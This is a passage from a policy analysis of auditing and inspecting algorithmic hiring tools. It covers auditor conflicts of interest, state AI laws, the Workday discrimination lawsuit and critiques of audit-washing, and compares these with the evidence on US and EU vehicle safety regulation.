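The company also runs the tests, and the auditor only verifies them. Lam and colleagues wrote the framework at the auditing firm BABL AI and have used it for audits under the New York law. They argue that auditors are more impartial when they are not judging their own tests, but concede that having auditors test the system directly may guard better against rubber-stamping. For discrimination, direct testing seems safer, because a company that picks the data and runs the test controls most of what the auditor sees.

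Who writes the criteria also matters. The criteria on accountability and risk assessment go beyond what the New York law explicitly requires, so a private firm decided part of what a public duty means. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes a field driven largely by traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and venture capital. A regulator could adopt or reject criteria that such groups draft, and would also have to decide how detailed they should be. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based, but they also cite research suggesting that very detailed standards encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

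### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A vendor that dislikes an audit can hire a different firm next year. An auditor who gives a client a failing result therefore risks losing future fees, and perhaps consulting work worth more than the audit.

Raji and colleagues found evidence of this conflict of interest in many industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. Emissions testing stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Familiarity has a similar effect. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

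Audits of hiring tools have had the same problem. The vendor pymetrics paid academics to audit its software and helped frame their questions, and several of its employees co-wrote the published study. The academics did examine the code and test it on deliberately biased data, but other researchers wrote an open letter objecting to pymetrics marketing the work as a third-party audit.

The best evidence that public rules can make auditors more accurate comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the trial, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a common pool and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors reported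 more accurately, and the factories then polluted less.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show the effect of payment alone, although Raji and colleagues present it as evidence about payment. Pollution audits are also easier to recheck than discrimination audits. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether an employer had a good reason for its cut-off.

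Vendors of hiring tools could pay into a fund, and a regulator could choose an accredited auditor at random for each audit, so that vendors could no longer reward leniency. But an auditor who is new to a system needs time to understand it, and studies of mandatory rotation in financial auditing have had mixed results. Random selection would also achieve less if only a few firms could do the work.

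Another possible remedy is to let rejected applicants or a regulator sue an auditor for a false certificate, so that the auditor has something to lose by pleasing the client. Courts would need criteria clear enough to distinguish a false certificate from a reasonable judgement. Liability might also drive out small audit firms, which could struggle to get insurance.

Few existing systems use private auditors without letting the audited company choose them. Raji and colleagues compared 13 US audit systems, in fields from organic food to nursing homes, on features such as who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens after the audit. Ten were third-party systems. In six of these, the company chose and paid a private auditor, while public bodies ran the other four. All six private systems required auditors to be accredited, but only two required companies to change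 auditors periodically. The EU's rules for large online platforms also let the platforms choose and pay their auditors. The comparison does not measure how well each system works, so the popularity of company-paid auditing is weak evidence in its favour.

### Accreditation, access and supervision

The value of accreditation depends on the training behind it. In one study of supply chains, better-trained audit teams found significantly more violations. But several studies of compulsory state licences for accountants, dentists and teachers found no improvement in quality, and licences also tend to reduce the number of people who can offer a service. Raji and colleagues therefore lean towards accreditation by a professional body, with some public oversight.

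People in the field were less keen on accrediting auditors. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, accreditation was among the three least popular of 13 policy options, although 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits. Self-interest may explain some of the auditors' reluctance, but most respondents were not auditors.

Access to confidential information may matter more. All 13 systems in the comparison gave the examiner some way to obtain it. By contrast, 58% of the contractors who audited algorithms for clients told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that they lacked necessary access to data or technical details. When HireVue hired Cathy O'Neil's firm, the auditors reviewed documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Trade secrets need not prevent proper testing. In NIST's face recognition tests, companies run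 their models through a special interface that protects their secrets.

HireVue then required readers of the report to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the findings, a practice often called audit-washing. A public register of audit summaries would make such misrepresentation harder. Financial regulation offers a compromise for faults that can be repaired. The accounting oversight board does not publish certain criticisms of an audit firm if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

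The board's record is the best evidence that supervision can improve private auditing even when clients still pay their auditors. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. The two groups often work in different countries, so they may differ in other ways. Another study found that the board's inspections led weaker auditors to leave the market.

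### What happened after an audit of face analysis software

In 2018 Buolamwini and another computer scientist, Timnit Gebru, published "Gender Shades", an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on pictures of members of parliament. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. For darker-skinned women, accuracy was 65.3% for IBM, 65.5% for Megvii and just under 80% for Microsoft.

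*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018. All three companies had released new software within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The second audit also tested software from two companies that the first had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems* reports that Amazon's software mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time. This was nearly as bad as IBM's and Megvii's results before the publicity.

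The speed of the improvement suggests that public criticism worked. But the researchers tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so the study can't show whether companies left out of the first audit were also improving. The three named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, and may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

The study cannot show what compulsory audits would achieve. Buolamwini and Gebru chose well-known companies, took no fee from them and attracted worldwide press coverage. A compulsory scheme would produce many routine reports, mostly about vendors unknown to the public, and the vendors' customers might not read them. But a law could also impose penalties and give auditors access to the companies' data, and the researchers had neither.

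### Licensed private verifiers

Since 2025, US lawmakers have proposed that governments license or designate private bodies to verify AI systems. An early version of California's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

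The version that became law on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which a state agency must draw up criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Companies do not have to hire these organisations, which may accept payment from the companies they assess as long as it does not depend on the result.

From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from selling certain AI audits. It covers audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, which could include controls against discrimination. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in the matter as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. The state can deregister auditors who break the rules.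 But the law lets clients pay their auditors, and requires auditors to give their reports to the client, not the public.

Neither law requires companies to be audited. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted in July that the state had not enacted any of several bills requiring independent AI audits. Industry groups had objected that the field lacked standards and enough resources for complex audits. One of the bills, AB 1018, would have required developers whose systems make or support important decisions about people to assess disparate impact and undergo independent audits. Amendments in August 2026 narrowed it substantially, and on 1 September GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still listed it as awaiting a vote in its second chamber.

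Illinois did make audits compulsory, but to check whether developers comply with rules on catastrophic risks, not whether their models discriminate. A law signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement has not yet taken effect.

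A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would combine licensed verifiers with compulsory audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026. It has not become law, and it too covers only the largest developers of advanced models. Virginia has ordered a study of verification organisations, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification* (2026). A Connecticut bill would let the state approve up to five verifiers, and was awaiting the governor's signature at the time of that report.

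The AI company Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. The California and Illinois laws do neither, and they let companies choose their own auditors.

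## The case against an inspection regime

Some critics think inspection would do more harm than good. They expect special rules for software to push companies back to human judgement, and point out that discrimination law already covers whatever a company's software does. Other critics think audits are too weak, and that a favourable report can protect a system that nobody should have built.

### Rules that apply only to software

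New and Castro (2018) responded to Tutt and Shneiderman in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Like the AI Now Institute, they argue that judging an algorithm requires knowledge of the field it is used in. They say one agency for all algorithmic decisions makes no more sense than one for all human decisions, which few people would want. They add that a new agency would struggle to recruit technical staff, as existing agencies do.

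These points count against a single agency, but not against inspectors inside existing regulators. New and Castro want those regulators to have the money to hire people who can scrutinise algorithms.

New and Castro also object more generally to special rules for algorithms. People discriminate too. Employers turn down qualified applicants with African-American-sounding names, and taxi drivers pass by passengers because of their race. Yet no law makes an employer publish its reasons for rejecting each résumé. If the law demands explanations only when software is involved, a company can avoid giving them by using people instead. New and Castro also warn that companies "would simply stop using algorithms" if regulators punished every harm severely, however careful the company had been.

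Suppose an employer's screening tool saves $15,000 of recruiters' time a year, but a yearly audit of the tool costs $20,000. The employer drops the tool, and recruiters screen applicants instead. If the tool's impact ratio for women was 0.85 and the recruiters' is 0.75, the audit law has made things worse for women, and nobody will find out because nobody audits recruiters. New and Castro infer this effect from incentives rather than from data on companies that gave up their tools, so its size is uncertain.

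A law could avoid the problem by requiring employers to report selection rates whatever method they use to choose people. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 already cover interviews as well as tests. This would cost more because it would include employers that use no software at all. There is still some reason to check software more closely. New and Castro themselves note that a loan officer assesses a handful of applications a week, while a flawed algorithm can misjudge hundreds across a whole bank.

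Opponents of inspection expect the market to remove most biased tools anyway. A bank that refuses good borrowers loses money, and no employer would buy screening software known to be racially biased. But somebody has to discover the bias first, and the employer may have little reason to look. For example, suppose 400 people apply for ten jobs and 100 of them, half men and half women, would do the work well. A tool that wrongly rejects half of the suitable women still leaves 75 suitable people for the ten jobs, so the employer will hardly notice the loss.

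New and Castro accept that the market sometimes fails. A court that uses a biased tool for parole decisions suffers little of the harm, and a jobs board whose advertising algorithm favours one race through postal codes has no strong profit motive to investigate. They would require public agencies to assess the impact of algorithms used for important decisions, such as those on benefits. So the disagreement over inspection is partly about how often a company can ignore the people its software harms. Employers can probably do so often in hiring, because they usually have more suitable applicants than jobs.

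### Punishing harm instead of inspecting for it

In place of inspection, New and Castro propose what they call algorithmic accountability. Existing regulators would act when an algorithm broke the law and caused significant harm, and would focus on the deployer instead of the vendor. They would first ask whether the deployer could verify that the algorithm worked as intended, for instance by applying it consistently and checking the results. They would then ask whether the deployer could find and correct harmful outcomes, for instance through bias tests. A deployer that failed either check would face a heavier penalty. If it passed both, regulators would weigh the harm against the algorithm's benefits before deciding on a sanction.

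This would encourage companies to test their tools without prescribing how. But it is more lenient than the disparate impact doctrine, under which an employer's good intentions are no defence. A careful employer whose tool excluded older applicants might escape sanction because the tool had saved money and found good staff. That is hard to reconcile with New and Castro's own principle that the same law should govern human and algorithmic decisions.

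Some states have stayed closer to that principle. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use postal codes as a stand-in for a protected group, and they must give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The amendments do not require an audit, so employers may decide how much to test their tools, if at all, as long as the tools do not discriminate.

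Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer could not, for example, escape liability by arguing that the software made the choice.

Laws of this kind cost honest companies little and leave them free to choose their methods, but they depend on somebody noticing the discrimination. Suppose a tool advances 30% of younger applicants and 20% of those over 40, an impact ratio of 0.67. Of every 100 older applicants, the tool rejects 80, but it would have rejected 70 even at the younger group's rate. None of the 80 can tell whether age made the difference, and being notified that the employer uses AI would not help them find out.

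### What the Workday lawsuit has uncovered

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, which made him and the other plaintiffs suspect that no person had read the applications. The judge threw out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claim.

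The lawsuit has forced Workday to reveal facts that no applicant could have discovered. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. The feature extracts the skills in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it on or off. Workday denied that it recommended anyone, but the court replied that software can take part in a decision without rejecting people automatically.

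The plaintiffs also cite a Workday witness, who said that in 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million offers. At about 13 applications per offer, rejection is the normal result. A long run of rejections is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, and the plaintiffs need to compare results across groups.

The people affected were hard to find. Workday did not want to disclose its customer list, so the court proposed a workaround in its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025). Applicants over 40 would list every employer to which they had applied through Workday since September 2020, and an administrator would check those employers against a confidential list of those that had switched on the AI features. Anyone with a match could join the suit, and the lawyers would then ask the employers how the software had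 rated that person. The notice inviting applicants to join would appear on social media but not on Workday's own platform, so an applicant who missed it might never learn of the case.

More than 15,000 people joined the age discrimination case against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. If that is correct, nearly four years of litigation have not produced the basic calculation for an age discrimination claim.

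Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes whether or not the employer had switched on a challenged feature (112 employers had, and nearly 500 had not). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the applicants describe being rejected or hearing nothing, which is what happens to most applications anyway. A useful comparison would need the selection rates for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

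A hearing on 9 March 2027 will consider whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group, not whether the software discriminates. An inspector with access to the same records could have started by asking Workday for its customer list and the ratings, without having to find 15,000 volunteers. But the inspector would also need people's ages, and might have to get them from another source.

The case also tests New and Castro's advice to focus on deployers. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If regulators could pursue only the employers, each case would cover one employer's records, and a fault in the shared software could look like chance in every case. The plaintiffs' approach is also difficult, because employers set up the features differently and a person may still have made the final choice.

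### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Applying the law to outcomes works only if somebody enforces it. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, which left the people who had filed them to sue on their own. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

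The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. Bloomberg Government notes that the agency relied on AI guidance it later deleted. The order did not repeal Title VII, and Mobley's suit continues. But an applicant must now usually find a lawyer willing to take a costly statistical case without the agency's help.

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill would have banned state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December Trump signed an order that set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, as the privacy group EPIC has maintained (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy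 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft that would combine licensed verifiers with compulsory audits, would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws on AI development. If that is right, a state could probably still regulate how an employer uses a hiring tool.

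### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer to an inspection regime than the Illinois amendments do. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to conduct their own impact assessments, and the attorney general could have demanded the results.

The act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later, senators introduced a replacement, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws,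 told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and no longer requires impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It gives individuals rights instead. An employer, lender or other deployer must tell people that it uses an automated system to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. They can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

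This is a real improvement for an applicant with a wrong employment date on file, but it would do less for an older applicant whom an accurate but badly designed tool had marked down. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not extend the right of correction to scores or predictions, and the disclosures it lists do not include results for different groups. The law also leaves out advertising, so it would not cover the jobs board that New and Castro gave as an example of market failure.

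The attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law creates no new right to sue, but it sets rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers in suits under existing discrimination law. It also voids contract terms that would compensate a company for its own discriminatory use of such a system, according to Holland & Knight (2026). An employer therefore can't pass that cost on to its vendor, so it has some reason to check what it buys.

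The law starts on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Colorado has moved towards New and Castro's position without testing whether compulsory assessment reduces discrimination. Its history shows only that such assessment is politically fragile.

### Audits that protect the company

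Critics who think audits are too weak worry more that audits will benefit companies than that they will burden them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, describes how a poor audit gives false assurance that a company obeys the law and, at worst, helps excuse the harm it was meant to prevent. Their term "audit-washing" covers both this false assurance and the kind of misrepresentation that critics accused HireVue of.

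When the FTC settles with a company over privacy violations, it often requires the company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, but court rulings suggested that the company had broken federal wiretapping law during the period it covered. The assessment measured Google against Google's own goals, so it could be accurate and still provide little evidence of whether the company was obeying the law.

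Facebook's civil rights audit failed in a different way, because the company had no obligation to follow the auditors' advice. In 2018 the company hired Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead the audit, and in 2020 the auditors published a harshly critical 89-page report. Facebook's chief operating officer said that the company would not make every change they called for. The audit dealt more with the company's policies than its algorithms, but an algorithm audit without enforcement would have the same weakness.

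Goodman and Trehu still favour audits, but want rules on who conducts them, what they cover, what they are for and which standards they apply. The AI Now Institute asked in 2018 for sector regulators to audit AI, but by 2023 it was more sceptical. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits*, it argued that technical audits treat bias as a flaw that engineers can repair, and so draw attention away from whether anyone should use the system at all. It also warned that audits could strengthen the large technology companies, which have the data and the money to shape how auditing is done. The institute wanted to require companies to show that they were not doing harm, and to ban some uses outright.

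Bans avoid the problem of lenient auditors, and they suit uses that are wrong however well the software works. They work less well for hiring or lending, where someone must choose among applicants. If a government banned all hiring tools, recruiters would make the choice, with the biases that New and Castro describe. Requiring companies to prove their tools harmless would not remove the need for audits, because someone would have to check the proof.

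### Audits that start after the goal is chosen

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that even an honest and competent audit can miss the main problem. Their example is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. They conclude that an audit that begins after an institution has set the goal "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this "bias laundering" because the political choice of what to predict reaches the public with an auditor's approval.

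A city might use a model to choose which benefit claimants to check for fraud, with everyone it flags waiting six weeks for payment. If the model wrongly flagged honest claimants at the same rate in every ethnic group, it would pass a test that compares error rates, and the city could report lower costs. But the savings would come at the expense of honest claimants who go without money for six weeks, a harm the test does not measure.

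Ragnedda and Ruiu would have auditors ask four more questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the cost of errors and delays?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

In the city's case, an auditor would have to record the six-week wait as part of the system's performance and check whether a claimant can reach an official with authority to release the money. Affected people would also have a say in the system's goals before it launches. Ragnedda and Ruiu see no need for a new agency or more auditors, because governments could add these questions to impact assessments, purchasing rules and other existing procedures.

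The questions about control and appeals are fairly easy to turn into audit criteria, because an auditor can read a contract or follow an appeal. The questions about goals and benefits are harder. An auditor can record that the city chose to look for fraud rather than for people missing out on benefits, but has no standard for judging that choice. Someone with political authority must make that judgement.

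Ragnedda and Ruiu also understate how much discrimination law already limits the goals a firm can set for its algorithm. If a data-entry firm trained its tool to predict hours at work, a rejected woman could win her case by showing that predicting output would serve the firm equally well and exclude fewer women. Disparate impact law allows this argument, although an audit limited to impact ratios would not cover it.

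### A public inspector with power to forbid use

Two of these criticisms would not apply to an inspector who can forbid the use of a tool. The inspector would not depend on the vendor for fees, and a company could not shelve the findings as Facebook could. But an inspectorate short of staff might still rely on assessments that companies obtain, as the FTC did with Google despite its legal power over the company.

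Public inspection could even make false assurance more dangerous, because a public certificate carries more weight than a private one. An employer sued by rejected applicants would show the certificate to the court. A statute could reduce this risk by providing that a passed inspection is no defence to a discrimination claim, and by requiring the certificate to list the uses and cut-offs the inspector examined.

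The objection about goals applies to public inspectors almost unchanged. If their statute limits them to measuring selection rates, they will approve any policy that produces acceptable rates. Lawmakers could let them ask whether the predicted outcome is relevant and whether predicting a different one would do less harm, as a court can in a disparate impact case. But it would be odd for an inspector to decide whether a city should run fraud checks at all, since the city's elected council is supposed to decide that.

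New and Castro's warning about human substitutes matters more when an inspector can ban a tool, because an employer that loses its tool will keep hiring by some other method. Before banning a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75, the inspector should find out what ratio the employer's recruiters produce without it. If theirs is 0.65, the inspector would do better to order a repair and leave the tool in use in the meantime.

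A change of government can stop public inspectors from looking for disparate impact, a risk that neither group of critics emphasises. When the EEOC closed its disparate impact charges, private lawsuits such as Mobley's could continue. A law that creates inspectors could provide the same safeguard by also letting applicants sue and giving them access to the inspectors' findings.

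## What vehicle safety regulation does and how well it works

People who want to regulate algorithms "like cars" could mean any of five measures. Governments set safety standards for new cars. They either approve each design before sale or let manufacturers certify their own. Testing organisations publish crash-test ratings. Regulators investigate defects and oversee recalls, and many countries require regular inspections of cars in use. The evidence that these measures save lives is much stronger for some than for others.

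### Standards that manufacturers certify themselves

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Many of these standards specify what a car must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer. In a frontal crash test, for example, the forces on a dummy's head and chest must stay below fixed limits. The manufacturer tests its own design, certifies that it complies and starts selling the car. NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and tests them itself. If a car fails, the manufacturer usually has to recall it.

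*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the technologies used to meet these standards saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. Manufacturers had fitted some of the technologies voluntarily, so the study credits the standards with saving 552,174 of those lives, or 64%. NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with saving all 860,000.

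The estimates build on evaluations of individual technologies, which NHTSA began in 1975. Researchers compare crash records for cars with and without a technology, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, to estimate the share of deaths it prevents. A statistical model then combines the results for all the technologies. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes the model as applied to an earlier period.

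NHTSA is judging its own work here, and prevented deaths can't be observed directly. The journalist Christopher Jensen reported that the agency itself said no database could produce exact counts of lives saved. The division between required and voluntary technology also depends on assumptions about what manufacturers would have done without a rule. Simons and colleagues estimate that the technology attributable to the standards cost $586 billion and produced $10.9 trillion in benefits, including the value of avoiding pain and early death. Even if the study had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

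Seat belts and stability control produced the largest safety gains, and drivers deserve some of the credit for wearing their belts. Seat belts had been in cars since the 1960s, but fewer than 15% of people wore them in 1983, compared with more than 80% by 2007.

### Approval before sale, and the Volkswagen case

The European Union requires type approval. A manufacturer applies to the authority of any member state and supplies technical documents and sample cars. A designated laboratory tests the samples or supervises the manufacturer's tests. If the cars pass, the authority issues an approval valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type, and the authority periodically checks that the cars being produced still match.

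It is hard to tell whether this makes cars safer than self-certification does. Many European countries have lower road death rates than the United States, but they also differ in speeds, roads and how much people drive.

The Volkswagen case exposed a weakness in approving cars through a predictable test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although it met the limit in the laboratory. Californian and federal regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted installing software that made its diesel cars run cleaner during tests than on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

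The United States also requires a government certificate before sale for emissions, though not for crash safety, so officials in both the United States and Europe had approved these cars. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment's summary of what the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities later told the European Parliament, none of them had checked how cars performed outside the approval test or enforced a ban on such software that had been law since 2007.

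The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by telling manufacturers to expect additional tests that they could not predict. The EU added a road test to its approval procedure and made it mandatory to test cars already on the road. The European Commission can now review the work of national authorities, test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties, according to the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions and policies. *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain* reports that the auditors still warned that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests and that high costs might limit independent testing.

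### Published crash-test ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and rates them from "good" to "poor". It cannot stop anyone from selling a car rated "poor", but buyers can see the rating. NHTSA and a European programme also publish ratings.

IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reports that in left-side crashes, drivers of cars rated good in the side-impact test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The underlying study, Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, covered only cars with side airbags and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. It compared people who had all been in a crash, so it matters less that cautious people may prefer safer cars.

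This shows that the test measures something real. It is harder to show that publishing the results made manufacturers improve their cars, though the timing fits. Of the 2004–06 models the institute tested, 27% earned a good side-impact rating and 41% a poor one. For 2014–17 models, the figures were 93% and 1%. NHTSA tightened its own side-impact standard during those years, so publishing the ratings probably explains only part of the improvement.

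Once nearly every car earns the top rating, the test no longer helps buyers choose. In 2012 the institute added a harder frontal test, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits the barrier. Drivers of cars rated good in that test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Manufacturers also learned to design cars for the test, which at first covered only the driver's side. In 2016 the institute crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating.

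### Defect investigations and recalls

NHTSA's investigators search drivers' complaints and manufacturers' reports for signs of defects. If they see a pattern, they open a preliminary investigation, which they aim to finish within 120 days. A full engineering analysis may follow, with a target of less than a year. The agency can then press the manufacturer for a recall and, if necessary, order one, which the transport safety board, Shneiderman's model, cannot do. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, because the law requires them to report safety defects they discover. They must notify owners, repair the cars free of charge and report how many they have repaired. In 2024, NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment.

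Recalls seem to prevent some accidents. *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (2011) combined accident records of individual American drivers with recall data for each model. A 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. Recalls for hazardous defects had a larger effect, and models had fewer accidents in later years if more of their owners got the repair done.

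NHTSA's investigations are slow. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), which audits the Department of Transportation, reviewed a sample of them to see whether staff had adequate tools and resources. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed NHTSA's own time targets. NHTSA introduced new procedures in 2020, but the delays continued. Motor1 reports that 33 of the 35 investigations in the whole sample, which included 2021, were late.

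People can die when an investigation is slow. General Motors did not recall cars with a faulty ignition switch until 2014, about a decade after some of its engineers learned of the problem. The switch could shut off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags, and a compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints but had not opened a formal investigation. A later audit found weak data analysis and problems with staffing and training, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

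### Regular inspection of cars in use

In a periodic inspection, a mechanic checks parts that wear out, such as brakes, tyres, lights and steering. The owner must repair any serious fault to get a certificate. By 2020, 18 of the 32 US states that had such programmes in 1976 had dropped them. Texas has since ended inspections for non-commercial vehicles, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Changes Now in Effect*. Collin (2026) told Vermont's legislature that New Hampshire had voted to do the same, but that a federal judge blocked the repeal early in 2026.

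Inspections find faults. In one year, nearly 173,500 of the 1.2 million cars inspected in New Hampshire failed on the first attempt, according to the Concord Monitor. But it is unclear whether repairing these faults prevents crashes.

The only randomised trial took place in Norway. Researchers assigned 46,000 cars to an inspection every year for three years, 46,000 to a single inspection and 112,000 to none. The inspected cars were in better condition, but the three groups had similar accident rates. *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries* (Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues, 2021) points out that Norwegian officials were also stopping up to 20% of all cars each year for roadside checks, which may have hidden a benefit. The trial also covered only cars between seven and 11 years old.

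One review found only six studies that met its standards, and their results conflict. Two linked more inspection to 8% or 9% fewer crashes. A New Zealand study found that drivers without a valid certificate were about two to three times as likely to be in a serious crash, though such drivers may take more risks in general. A later Norwegian study found that crash rates rose after inspections, perhaps because owners trusted their cars more and drove less carefully. The review concluded that inspection may reduce crashes slightly but could not establish this.

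Evidence from US states is also mixed. In *It's No Accident* (2018), Hoagland and Woolley studied New Jersey, which stopped safety inspections in August 2010. They compared it with a "synthetic" New Jersey, a weighted mix of states that had kept inspections and whose earlier death rates had followed a similar path. In the five years after inspections stopped, deaths in crashes involving mechanical failure did not rise significantly in New Jersey relative to this mix.

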